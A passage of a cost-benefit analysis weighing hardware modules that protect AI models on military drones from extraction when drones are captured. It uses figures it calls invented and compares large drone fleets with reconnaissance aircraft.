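number of drones × added cost per drone < reduction in the chance of a leak × cost of a leak

Fitting a $100 module to each of 30,000 drones would cost $3 million. If a leak is certain without the modules and would cost the army $20 million in retraining and failed missions, the modules would have to reduce the chance of a leak by at least 15 percentage points to justify their cost.

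That is harder than it sounds, because a captor needs to succeed only once. If 300 drones land intact and the captor has a 1% chance of extracting the model from each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The module reduces the chance of a leak by only five percentage points, which is worth $1 million. These figures are invented, and the module would be worth more if it delayed the leak until the army had replaced the model. But they show why a lock that usually works may still be a poor purchase for a very large fleet. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the scale the Pentagon wants. A $100 module on each of 300,000 drones would cost $30 million.

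Cheap drones can still use measures that need no extra parts, such as a Jetson's secure boot and disk encryption, or a key loaded over a cable at launch.

The same calculation favours much stronger protection for large reconnaissance aircraft. If an air force loses two a year, and the chance of extraction from each is the same 1%, the chance of a leak that year is only about 2%. These aircraft can also carry the extra weight of certified encryptors and tamper sensors, and the air force can afford to buy them. It may eventually be able to add the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose.
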